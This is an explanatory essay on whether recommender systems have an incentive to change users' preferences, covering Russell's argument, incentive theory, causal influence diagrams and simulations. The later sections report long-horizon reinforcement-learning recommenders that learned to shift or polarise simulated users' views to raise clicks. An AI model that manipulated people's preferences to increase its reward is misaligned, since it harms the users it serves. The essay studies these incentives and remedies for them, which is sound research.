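# Whether Short-Sighted Recommender Systems Have an Incentive to Change What Users Want

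## What would count as an incentive to change users?

A recommender system, or recommender, chooses which items a person sees next, such as posts in a social media feed, suggested videos, or products on a shop's front page. Most large recommenders learn what to show from records of what users did with earlier items. What people see can change what they like, so a recommender that learns from its users may also change their preferences. Researchers disagree about whether the learning process favours such changes or only causes them as a side effect.

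The best-known version of this worry comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell wrote that content-selection algorithms on social media typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. He argued that such an algorithm does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to look for items the user already likes, because it can then find items that the user is likely to click on. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this sense, so maximising clicks would favour extreme views. Russell remarks in the same passage, which Murray reproduces in *Algorithms That Change Us*, that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent".

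One step in this argument is imprecise, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but useless to a system that maximises clicks. Russell's later wording avoids this problem. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he said that the way to maximise click-through is to send people a chain of content that makes them more susceptible to whatever the system can send them later. He attributed this result to mathematical models, and said that the facts about real platforms were hidden in the companies' data. In written testimony to the US Senate (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023), he again based the claim on theory and simulations, and said that company secrecy made large-scale tests impossible.

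The testimony cites *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote. According to the paper, systems trained by "long-horizon optimization", meaning on outcomes that stretch well into the future, have direct incentives to manipulate users. The testimony describes recommenders trained to maximise clicks or engagement, but doesn't mention the long horizon. How well the paper supports the testimony depends largely on whether real recommenders are trained with one.

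In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2021, writing as zdgroff) raised a different, early doubt about Russell's claim in *Human Compatible*, calling it bold and surprising. Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, and doubted only that existing ones did. Freitas-Groff argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be swamped by noise and by the larger gain from showing people what they would already click on. Freitas-Groff added in the discussion that lasting change probably takes prolonged exposure, so a system would have to recommend many videos to achieve it, and the clicks on those videos should count for far more than any later change in the person's behaviour.

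The same post distinguished preferences from information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel will click on its later videos, so a recommender may gain by showing them the channel, but their underlying tastes need not have changed. A commenter, Ozzie Gooen, thought the distinction was too unclear to rely on much, and asked whether the division over abortion would count as a difference in preferences or in information. The objection matters in practice because an observer who sees only clicks cannot easily tell whether someone's tastes have changed or they have just discovered something they already would have liked.

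Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, was sceptical for another reason. He wrote on the Alignment Forum that recommenders do not deliberately do things or create plans in new situations. He was arguing that work on recommenders would teach little about aligning more capable AI, so the remark is not a direct reply to Russell. He found the popular arguments for worrying about recommenders weak, but wrote "who knows" about whether they pose a major problem.

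### How a recommender makes a feed

Whether training favours changing users depends on what is trained and which outcomes it is trained on. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, described how recommender systems work in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A platform may have far more posts than it can score before a feed loads, so a fast first step, called candidate selection, narrows them to a few hundred. A ranking model, or ranker, then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each remaining post, based in effect on how similar users responded to similar posts in the past.

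The recommender next combines the estimates into one number per post. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula of 2018, as Narayanan reconstructs it from leaked documents and public statements, has at its core a weighted sum:

score(user, post) = Σₖ wₖ × P(user does k with the post)

Here k runs over kinds of interaction, such as liking or commenting. The ranker learns the probabilities P from data, while engineers set the weights wₖ by hand. Facebook then adjusted the result for the user's closeness to whoever posted the item, and made further changes for variety. Narayanan thinks that with the closeness adjustment, Facebook deliberately gave up some short-term engagement for long-term satisfaction, which the algorithm could not measure.

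Platforms care about the long term, including whether users keep coming back. According to Narayanan, they rely on engagement because nobody has a good way to trace one ranking decision to its long-term effects, whereas a platform can see immediately whether a user responds to a post. But users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok.

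Platforms' own descriptions from 2026 match this outline. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers posts from accounts that a user follows. A lightweight model picks about 700 of these posts, and the system then scores and ranks about 500. It predicts, among other things, whether the user will skip a post, share it in a direct message or spend time on it. It also predicts an effect beyond the post itself, which is how likely the first post is to keep the user spending time in the feed during that session. X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its main feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). According to X's documentation, a single large model predicts the probabilities of various engagements, and the final score is again a weighted combination.

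In the last step, the platform trains later versions of the ranker on logs of users' responses. Jingjing Zhang, of Indiana University, describes users and recommenders as being in a continuous feedback loop, in which the response to one recommendation often serves to improve the next. Platforms publish little about how often they retrain. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* says only that the models behind suggested posts on Facebook "change frequently as the system learns and improves over time". Whatever the interval, if a recommender changes its users, its later versions will be trained on the changed users' responses.

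Krueger, Maharaj and Leike named this circle auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). ADS is a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own outputs. In a recommender, the mix of users may shift, as when inflammatory articles attract some readers and repel others, or a given user's interests may shift. Only the second is a change of preference, though both can raise the same score.

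### What training counts

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines supervised learning as training in which an algorithm receives labelled examples and produces a rule for labelling new ones. For a ranker, each example consists of a user, a post and the circumstances, and the label records what happened, such as a click, a share or the number of seconds watched. The model only predicts these labels, but once the recommender sorts posts by the predictions, it has a policy, meaning a rule for which post to show in each situation.

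Reinforcement learning, or RL, trains the policy directly. The system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts the policy so as to collect more reward, usually over many steps. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9, a click ten steps ahead counts for about a third of a click now. With γ at 0, only the present click counts, and the training is myopic. The horizon is how far ahead the outcomes that count towards the training objective reach.

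A made-up case shows how much the horizon can matter. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of clicking on item A, which leaves their tastes unchanged, so the chance of a click on each of the next ten visits is also 10%. Item B has only an 8% chance of a click now, but it changes the user so that the chance on each of those later visits rises to 12%. Myopic training favours A because it counts only the current click. If all eleven visits count equally, training favours B, which brings 1.28 expected clicks to A's 1.10. Training starts to favour B once the discount factor per visit exceeds about one half.

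Freitas-Groff objects that real cases look different. If B raised the later click rate only from 10% to 10.1%, it would add 0.01 clicks over ten visits, less than the 0.02 lost at the start, so A would win at any discount factor. Noise would also make the effect hard to detect, since telling 10.1% from 10% reliably takes well over a million observations of each kind. This is less of an obstacle for a large platform such as TikTok, which Narayanan estimates may hold records of roughly a quadrillion interactions. It is harder to connect a click next week with an item shown today, and a learner can do so only if its training takes the later click into account.

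### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues define "incentive" without reference to feelings or intentions, unlike in ordinary speech. They split it into several properties that a learner's situation can have. Their running example is a recommender that raises its score by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

| The incentive is … | Definition | In the example |
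|---|---|---|
| present | The behaviour would improve performance, such as accuracy or reward. | Some types of user are easier to predict than others, so accuracy rises when the difficult ones leave. |
| hidden | The learner would not come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, however great its capacity and training. | A myopic algorithm does not see how its recommendations affect who stays. |
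| revealed | Given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. | An outer process compares several recommenders by their results and copies the best, so departures affect which ones survive. |
| pursued | The learner actually performs the behaviour. | The recommender shows items that drive the difficult users away. |

The score in this example is accuracy. If it were total clicks, losing a user who sometimes clicks would usually lower the score, and the incentive might vanish or change direction. A claim that recommenders have an incentive to change users is therefore incomplete without the score and the period over which it is measured.

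A recommender system as a whole can also have an incentive that is hidden from the part that learns. The system might gain many clicks over a month by altering its users' tastes, while its ranker trains on one click at a time. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is then present, but the training may or may not reveal it. They call hiding an incentive a useful but potentially brittle safeguard, because an innocuous-looking change to the learning algorithm can undo it, as they found when they added an outer process to simulated learners.

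A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it lacks capacity or data, because of chance, or because another incentive dominates. Freitas-Groff's doubts fall under two of these reasons, since noise is a shortage of usable data and the gain from serving present tastes is a dominating incentive. Better models and more data could weaken both doubts. An argument that the incentive is hidden would hold up better, because by definition no amount of capacity or training leads a learner to pursue a hidden incentive while the training set-up stays the same.

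### Three different claims

Arguments about recommenders and preferences often run together three claims:

- The system changes users: people who use it come to want different things than they otherwise would have.
- Its training rewards changing users: the learning process favours one recommendation over another because of what the change in the user later brings in.
- It represents changing users as a goal: something inside the model stands for the user's future tastes, and the system selects items in order to bring those tastes about.

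Each claim needs different evidence. To show that a system changes users, researchers have to compare people who used it with similar people who did not. To show that training rewards the change, they have to know the labels or rewards, the time horizon, and how the company selects among models. Evidence that the system represents the change as a goal would come from its internal workings, or from flexible pursuit of the same end in unfamiliar circumstances.

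Krueger and colleagues point out that a behaviour may occur incidentally when nothing rewards it, and that lacking an incentive to change preferences does not give a system an incentive to preserve them. Training can also reward a change that the model does not represent. Among many candidate policies, it may favour one that shows a certain sort of video to a certain sort of user because such users later click more, even though nothing in the model represents their future tastes. Shah's remark about planning therefore counts against the model having a represented goal, but does not settle whether training rewards the change. Russell's *Human Compatible* makes it easy to confuse the two, because it likens the algorithm to a rational entity that modifies the user's mind to maximise its own reward.

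The dispute is about whether training rewards changing users. Two commenters on Freitas-Groff's post came close to stating this. SamClarke took Russell to mean that changing preferences is a good strategy for minimising the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. On that reading, SamClarke said, it doesn't matter whether the model "intends" anything. reallyeli preferred a simpler explanation, in which a system that maximises clicks shows people extreme political content because they click on it, and they become more extreme as a result.

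Both explanations predict the same feed and the same radicalised user, so we can't tell which is right by watching users. To separate them, the commenter reallyeli proposed a thought experiment in which extreme content does not make people's views any more predictable. If training would then select a model that shows less extreme content, the later change in users is part of what training rewards. The commenter guessed that training would select the same model anyway, because extreme content also draws clicks immediately.

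## Why does training on the next click give no credit for changing the user?

A general argument supports the commenter's guess. A ranker trained only to predict the next click gets no credit for later clicks, so it gets no credit for changing the user in ways that lead to them. Krueger and colleagues write that myopic learners have no incentive to shift their own data, "since it can only improve *future* performance".

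The argument rests on a comparison of what the two kinds of training optimise.

| | Supervised training on clicks | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | minimise the average of ℓ(f(xᵢ, aᵢ), yᵢ) over logged records i | maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … |
| Each term depends on | the user's recorded situation xᵢ, the item shown aᵢ and the response yᵢ | the user's state at that visit and the item that the policy then shows |
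| Effect of the present output on the other terms | none, because the records already exist | the item shown now can change the user, and so r₁, r₂ and all later rewards |

Here f is the ranker, y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and ℓ is a penalty for predicting badly. A common choice for ℓ is log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the ranker gave to what happened.

Each term in the supervised loss concerns one past showing of an item. If the same user came back the next day with different tastes, that visit is a separate record with its own x and y, and the ranker's output for the first record cannot change the second. In the reinforcement-learning objective, every term after r₀ depends on a later state of the user, which the first item may have influenced, and setting γ to 0 removes all of these terms.

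### A three-visit example

Suppose a user visits three times and sees one item each time. They click on item A with probability 0.5 whenever they see it. They click on item B with probability 0.4 the first time they see it, but seeing it once permanently raises this to 0.7.

| Plan | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

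A myopic ranker compares A's click probability of 0.5 with B's 0.4 and picks A. Showing A doesn't change the user, so the ranker picks A again on the second and third visits. With a discount factor γ, always showing A is worth 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ², and always showing B is worth 0.4 + 0.7γ + 0.7γ². B is worth more when 0.2γ + 0.2γ² exceeds 0.1, which happens when γ is above about 0.37. Over an unlimited number of visits, the threshold would fall to one third. If the change took two showings instead of one, B would bring 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.5 undiscounted clicks over three visits, the same as A, and B would need more visits to exceed A's total.

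The argument applies even to a ranker that makes the best possible predictions. For a new user, these are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so the recommender shows A. The ranker could contain an accurate model of how B changes people, and training would still not reward it for acting on that model. Suppose it overstated B's chance of a click as 0.6, so that the recommender showed B. Its average log loss on records of B shown to new users would be 0.754 instead of 0.673, and further training would push the prediction back towards 0.4.

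Overstating B would nevertheless lower the ranker's expected loss over the three visits, because it changes users and makes their clicks easier to predict. A click with a 70% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The total expected loss would be about 1.98 for the overstating ranker and about 2.08 for the accurate one, which leads the recommender to show A each time. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present but hidden, because training on stored records never connects the first prediction with the later reductions in loss. They compare this to the test set in ordinary machine learning. A model would score better by fitting itself to the test data, but developers keep those data out of its training.

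Training gives a myopic ranker no reason to change the user's tastes, but the ranker will still adapt to a change that has already happened. If a friend has sent the user item B, and the ranker's inputs include this, it will predict a 0.7 chance of a click on B, and the recommender will show B from then on.

Unlike the user in this example, Bob objects to changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes him as a user who wants never to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees gives the system a reward of −100 but makes him a believer, and each one after that gives +100. A system that maximises only the immediate reward shows Bob no conspiracy theories, while one that maximises the total reward over three or more steps makes him a believer.

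The same paper proves a more general result for simple cases where a person can change only once, cannot change back, and responds to each action in a fixed way. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, changing the person becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. Item B meets this condition, with 0.7 clicks per visit after the change and 0.5 without it.

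Myopia loses the platform 0.3 expected clicks in the three-visit example, and the loss can be far larger in other cases. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) studies users whose tastes are fixed, but who stay only as long as they like what they see. It proves that the best policy can outperform the myopic one by an arbitrarily large factor. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to look beyond the next click, even if they don't want to change anybody.

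### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

Researchers have turned this reasoning into a test on a graph called a causal influence diagram. Each node represents a decision, a utility (an outcome the decision-maker is trying to maximise), or some other variable. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker knows at the time.

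*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the students' test results, which the lecturer wants to improve. Illness also affects attendance, but the decision doesn't affect illness. The lecturer therefore has an incentive to control attendance, but not illness. Earlier work used a looser definition, under which a chess program has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it has no way to make that happen.

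*Agent Incentives* (2021) set out the version of the test that later work on recommenders uses. An instrumental control incentive over a variable is possible if, and only if, the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through that variable to the utility. When there is such a path, whether the incentive is actually present depends on the numbers used with the diagram.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues define the incentive in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining the decision split into two copies. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if changing the first copy changes the utility.

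In the three-visit example, suppose γ = 0.2 and the later visits show whichever item the user is then more likely to click. The best first item is A, which gives a discounted total of 0.62 clicks. If we change only the first item's effect on the user's preferences, so that their tastes develop as if they had seen B, the first click still has A's probability of 0.5 but the total rises to 0.668. The system therefore has a control incentive over the user's preferences under this definition, even though it would do worse by actually showing B at this discount factor. At γ = 0 the total is 0.5 in both cases, so there is no incentive. The incentive thus appears at discount factors well below 0.37, the point at which B becomes the best first item. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to measure an agent's degree of influence.

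Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew such a diagram for a recommender that acts over many steps. They gave the user's interests a node of their own, because click records don't fully reveal them. Two students may click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the cover photos. In simplified form, the path that matters is:

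item shown now → user's later interests → later clicks → later reward

A recommender trained on the sum of rewards can have a control incentive over the user's later interests, because they lie on a path from its decision to a reward. A one-step recommender is trained only on the reward for the present item. Seeing that item may still change the user, so the arrow from the decision to the later interests remains, but no path leads from those interests to the reward used in training. By this test, the one-step recommender has no incentive to control them.

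Kasirzadeh and Evans also define when a system exploits such an opportunity, by comparing the policy that training produces with the one it would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Without that effect, B would stay at 0.4, so reinforcement learning with γ = 1 would switch from B to A. The myopic ranker picks A with or without the effect.

The test strictly applies to a single decision. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends it to repeated decisions by fixing the policy for all later steps and analysing only the present one. Everitt and colleagues caution that this isn't always appropriate, because later policies may adapt. A ranker adapts if the company keeps retraining it on users its earlier versions changed, so a diagram of one training run may not describe the whole sequence of runs.

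### What the argument takes for granted

Training gives no credit for changing the user only if the period covered by the label ends before the change leads to more clicks. With a click label it usually does, since the user clicks within moments of seeing an item or not at all. But if the label counted clicks on this visit and the next, with the same item shown both times, B would score 1.1 and A 1.0, and an ordinary supervised model would rank B higher. Whether such a model still counts as myopic depends on how long a period its label covers.

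The argument also assumes that training takes the logged data as given. Textbook supervised learning treats the records as independent draws from a distribution that never changes. Krueger and colleagues note that if this were true of recommenders, there would be no incentive to shift the distribution. The assumption is false for a live system, where only the training method hides the incentive. Training offline, on stored records, is a common way to hide it.

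Bandit algorithms, which learn from the rewards of the options they try, usually make a similar assumption. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) points out that the standard approach assumes recommendations don't affect users' preferences. The paper drops this assumption and develops algorithms that deliberately steer a population's preferences. So a designer who includes influence in the model can make the algorithm optimise for steering people.

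For next-click training to give no credit for changing users, the ranker must also be able to distinguish changed users from unchanged ones. Suppose its inputs leave out the user's history, and its logs come from two groups, one that saw A on all three visits and one that saw B on all three. The records for B then average 1.8 / 3 = 0.6 clicks, and those for A average 0.5. The ranker will predict 0.6 for B whoever the user is, and the recommender will show B to new users too. Although the loss counts only the next click, earlier showings of B have raised the average label for B, so B beats A just as it would if clicks were totaled over three visits. Krueger and colleagues saw a related effect in a small game. In three of five runs, a learner with a discount factor of 0 mostly kept choosing an option that gave its reward only one step later, because the learner's previous action tended to match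 its present one.

Large platforms give their rankers much of the user's history, which makes this failure less likely in its pure form, but that history is incomplete. A user may have picked up a taste on another account, or so gradually that it barely shows in the recorded features. In those cases, the label mixes people at different stages of change.

Finally, the argument also requires that no process outside training selects the model for its results beyond the next click. If engineers compare two rankers over a month and keep the one that gets more clicks, they are selecting partly on later clicks that neither ranker got credit for in training.

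### Influence within a single step

Even if all these conditions hold, a recommender can gain by influencing the click it is predicting. A thumbnail may make a dull video look exciting, or a headline may make the reader angry enough to open the article. The ranker learns that such items get clicks, and the recommender moves them up the page. The recommender doesn't need a long horizon for this, because the influence affects the immediate click.

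*Agent Incentives* makes this point with a one-step recommender. In its diagram, the posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks on those same posts. Because the opinions lie between the decision and the reward, the test finds a possible control incentive even with only one step. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the argument from myopia concerns the user's interests on later visits, while this diagram concerns their opinions before the click. Whether the test finds an incentive here depends on which variables the diagram contains, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that it is often unclear which ones to include.

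They think it plausible that "one-timestep manipulative incentives" partly explain why clickbait and angry content spread on social media, though they acknowledge that social networks, and supply and demand for such content, probably contribute too. But platforms have had to deliberately push this material down the rankings, which fits the idea that the rankers had learned to favour it. This is evidence of influence over immediate clicks, but it leaves open whether anyone's tastes changed permanently.

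Clickbait also shows that a short horizon can make matters worse. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe a user who clicks on clickbait but then loses trust in the recommendations. A myopic system shows the clickbait, while one with a longer horizon shows ordinary news because the loss of trust would reduce its reward. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

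A longer horizon doesn't reliably remove bad influence either, since it may allow influence that takes many steps, such as encouraging addiction. In one example the paper constructs, the influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not optimal with two to five, optimal with six to fifteen, and no longer optimal with sixteen or more.

Part of the disagreement in this literature comes from different definitions of "incentive". In the 2024 paper, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy leaves the person's preferences different from what they would have been if the system had done nothing. This definition includes accidental side effects, which the graphical test leaves out, so a myopic ranker can have an incentive under the 2024 definition and none under the graphical test.

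For training, the difference between immediate influence and lasting preference change is when the effect produces clicks, not how long it persists. Suppose a new thumbnail raises B's chance of a click on the first visit from 0.4 to 0.55. The recommender now shows B, and the user's chance of clicking on it later rises to 0.7, as before. Training rewarded the thumbnail for the first click and gave no weight to the later ones. If seeing B had instead put the user off, so that the later chance fell to 0.1, the ranker would still have shown B on the first visit. When two thumbnails are equally likely to draw the first click, myopic training rewards them equally, even if only one has a lasting effect.

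The argument also depends on what counts as one step. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that in work on reinforcement-learning recommenders, an action can be a single item or a set of items. Suppose one post puts the reader in the mood to click the next. The first post gets credit for the second click if the label is the total number of clicks on the page, but not if the system records a separate click label for each post.

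The same problem can arise within a single session. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a recommender that draws people into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already spent on it. Meta's prediction of whether the first post will keep someone in the feed also gives that post credit for what happens after it. If the three visits in the example were three moments in one session, and the label were clicks per session, showing B throughout would score 1.8, against 1.5 for A. A supervised model that chose between the two sessions by this label would pick B, even though its training used no discount factor.

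## What do simulations of short-horizon and long-horizon recommenders show?

A reader can work out on paper which plan brings the most clicks in the three-visit example. A simulation tests whether a learning algorithm finds such a plan by trial and error. Researchers use artificial users because deliberately shifting real people's opinions would raise ethical problems, and because they can see simulated preferences directly, while a platform can only infer its users' preferences from clicks.

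### One learner with two horizons

In the 2022 paper that Russell cited to the US Senate, Carroll and colleagues trained the same algorithm with a short horizon and with a long one. They represent a user's taste and each item as directions on a circle. The engagement an item brings is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the user's taste, which is 1 if the two match, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. At each step the recommender picks one of six mixtures of content, and the user has to choose an item from it.

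Users choose partly at random. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to its share of the mixture multiplied by

e^(β × cosine)

so a higher β makes choices more predictable. Carroll and colleagues let β vary with the user's taste, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Given an even mixture of all content, a user at 270° would average an engagement of about 0.86 per choice, and a user at 80° only about 0.45. The simulation thus builds in Russell's premise that more predictable users are worth more to the system.

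The simulated users' tastes can also change. Users expect later feeds to contain even more of whatever dominates the current one, and they drift towards tastes that such feeds would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people choose their own preferences. All users start with tastes near 130°. With a random feed, their tastes stay fairly spread out but drift towards 80°.

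The researchers trained both recommenders with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They set the discount factor to 0.99 for the long-horizon policy and to 0 for the myopic one. They then calculated how engaging the items that users chose would have been under the users' initial tastes, and under the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The table gives totals per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

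| Policy | Engagement | Same items, initial tastes | Same items, random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy earned about 31% more engagement than the myopic one. It moved users far from where they started and concentrated them around 270° on the circle. The items users chose scored −0.08 under their initial tastes, so on average these items would not have appealed to them at the start.

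In this simulation, the myopic policy shifted users' preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon policy, but much less. It was not rewarded for later engagement during training, so the shift was probably a side effect of choosing content for the present step.

The comparison isolates the effect of the horizon well, but unlike the rankers that Meta and X describe, neither policy was a click predictor trained on stored records. To speed up training, the researchers also gave both policies statistical estimates of each user's initial and current tastes, which a real recommender would have to work out from behaviour.

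### Penalising the shift

Carroll and colleagues also tried to discourage manipulation without shortening the horizon. They picked out some "safe shifts", meaning changes in taste that they trusted not to be especially harmful, and penalised the recommender for departing from them. One safe shift was no change at all. The other was the change that a random feed would produce, as a rough stand-in for how tastes would develop without a recommender. In simplified notation, training then maximises the expected total of

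r − ν₁(r − r_initial) − ν₂(r − r_random)

Here r is the engagement with the chosen item under the user's actual tastes, r_initial and r_random are the engagement with that item under the two safe alternatives, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. The experiments set both ν₁ and ν₂ to one third, so the three kinds of engagement counted equally.

The penalty raised the long-horizon policy's summed score from 6.33 to 16.05. Part of this rise is automatic, because penalised training maximises that sum. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and ended below that of the ordinary myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it might matter a lot to a company that depends on advertising revenue.

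The penalty worked less well with a short horizon. The penalised myopic policy reached only 12.90 because it moved towards the safe tastes one step at a time and could not plan a path that stayed near them. Surprisingly, it also earned more engagement than the unpenalised myopic policy. This can happen because neither policy was trained on total engagement, so the one that gave less weight to the immediate click could, by accident, leave users with tastes that produced more engagement.

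A real company wouldn't know how its users' tastes change, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to predict users' tastes and choices. They used 10,000 simulated trajectories of ten steps each, keeping a quarter for validation. The data included only the mixtures on offer and the choices users made, but the researchers built into the network how choices depend on tastes. They then trained new long-horizon policies on users simulated by the network and tested them on the original simulated users. The penalised policy scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36.

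The network ranked the two policies correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised policy's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A company that used such a model to check a new recommender might therefore badly underestimate how much it would change users' preferences. A safe shift is also not necessarily good for the user. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system designed to keep preferences static, and that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

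Mariano and Frasca (2026) propose a similar remedy in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*. Their recommender optimises over an infinite horizon, and its objective rewards engagement but penalises polarisation and large departures from the opinions users would hold without recommendations. They prove that opinions settle if the weights on these terms meet certain conditions. If the weight on engagement is too high, the system can become unstable, so the penalties help only if a company is willing to make them large enough relative to engagement.

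### A political feed that learns to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that could increase its reward by changing users' political opinions. They had found a control incentive over users' hidden interests in their causal diagram, and the simulation tested whether a recommender would exploit it. They call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions to raise its long-term reward.

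They distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its reward is calculated. A recommender that polarises its users changes the people who click but keeps the rule of one point per click. Most remedies for reward tampering require that the system's observations reveal nothing about the hidden variable. A recommender can't meet this condition, because it learns about the hidden variable, users' interests, from its observations.

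One remedy that might still work in principle is to reward the system for the clicks that an early model of the user's tastes predicts, instead of the clicks it actually gets. But if a user later became interested in politics on their own, the system would keep showing them little political content. Carroll and colleagues' score for initial tastes has the same weakness.

In the simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user is represented by three click probabilities, one for each type of source. The "strong left" user starts with a probability of 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 0.75. Right-wing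 users' probability of clicking on right-wing articles changes in the same way when they see a left-wing article, while centrists' probabilities stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Evans based these rules on work by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. It observed only how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. Its discount factor was 0.999, so even the last article counted almost fully. With left-wing users, it learned a strategy in three phases:

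- In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles and so found out what kind of user it had.
- In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them.
- In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing articles to users who were now more partisan.

The system showed right-wing users the same sequence with left and right reversed, and showed centrists the centrist articles they liked. It also applied the three phases to four kinds of user absent from its training, so it had learned a general strategy and not just a fixed response to five people.

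However, deliberately polarising users brought little extra reward. A crude baseline recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks per article, and it collected about as many clicks as the Q-learning system. About three of the baseline's ten random articles would have come from the opposing side and polarised the user by chance. Even so, the result weakens the idea that manipulation gives a recommender a large advantage. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw a more worrying conclusion, which is that repeated training runs kept arriving at the manipulative policy even though other policies earned nearly as many clicks.

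Showing right-wing articles to a strong-left user increases total clicks only if the polarising effect is strong enough. If the recommender knows from the start that it has this user, 30 left-wing articles bring 12 expected clicks. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the left-wing click probability by a fixed factor p. Showing one right-wing article first brings 0.1 + 29 × 0.4 × p expected clicks, which exceeds 12 only if p is above about 1.026. At p = 1.1, seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would bring almost 18 clicks. At p = 1.02, showing even one right-wing article first would reduce expected clicks.

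Kasirzadeh and Evans trained no myopic version for comparison. A myopic learner that predicted clicks correctly would have no reason to show the strong-left user a right-wing article, because a left-wing one is four times as likely to get a click. Their experiment therefore supports the warning about long horizons but does not directly test the short-horizon defence.

### Slow changes and small gains

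A long horizon also doesn't ensure that a learner will find a way to change users. Sparr (2022) discusses shorter horizons as a safeguard in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis inspired by this simulation. In theory, an agent that learns only from short stretches of a user's time won't detect changes that take much longer to appear. Sparr adds that such an agent may still learn to influence people, and considers explicit penalties a better strategy.

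Unlike the argument about next-click training, which concerns what a learner gets credit for, this argument concerns what it can detect. A system that maximises clicks over ten recommendations gets credit for changing the user within those ten. But if tastes take a thousand recommendations to change noticeably, the system may never find anything worth exploiting. This protection depends on how quickly people change, so it could fail for a mood or a passing interest even if it held for deep political convictions.

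Slow change is also an obstacle for long-horizon learners. Sparr, like Freitas-Groff, thinks that immediate rewards may outweigh later effects that are tiny and noisy. A partial solution, called advantage amplification, is to repeat the same kind of recommendation for several steps so that its effects add up. If ten repetitions make an effect ten times as large and the noise stays the same, the system needs about a hundredth as many comparisons to detect it. The same technique that helps a recommender learn what satisfies people over months could equally help it learn how to change them.

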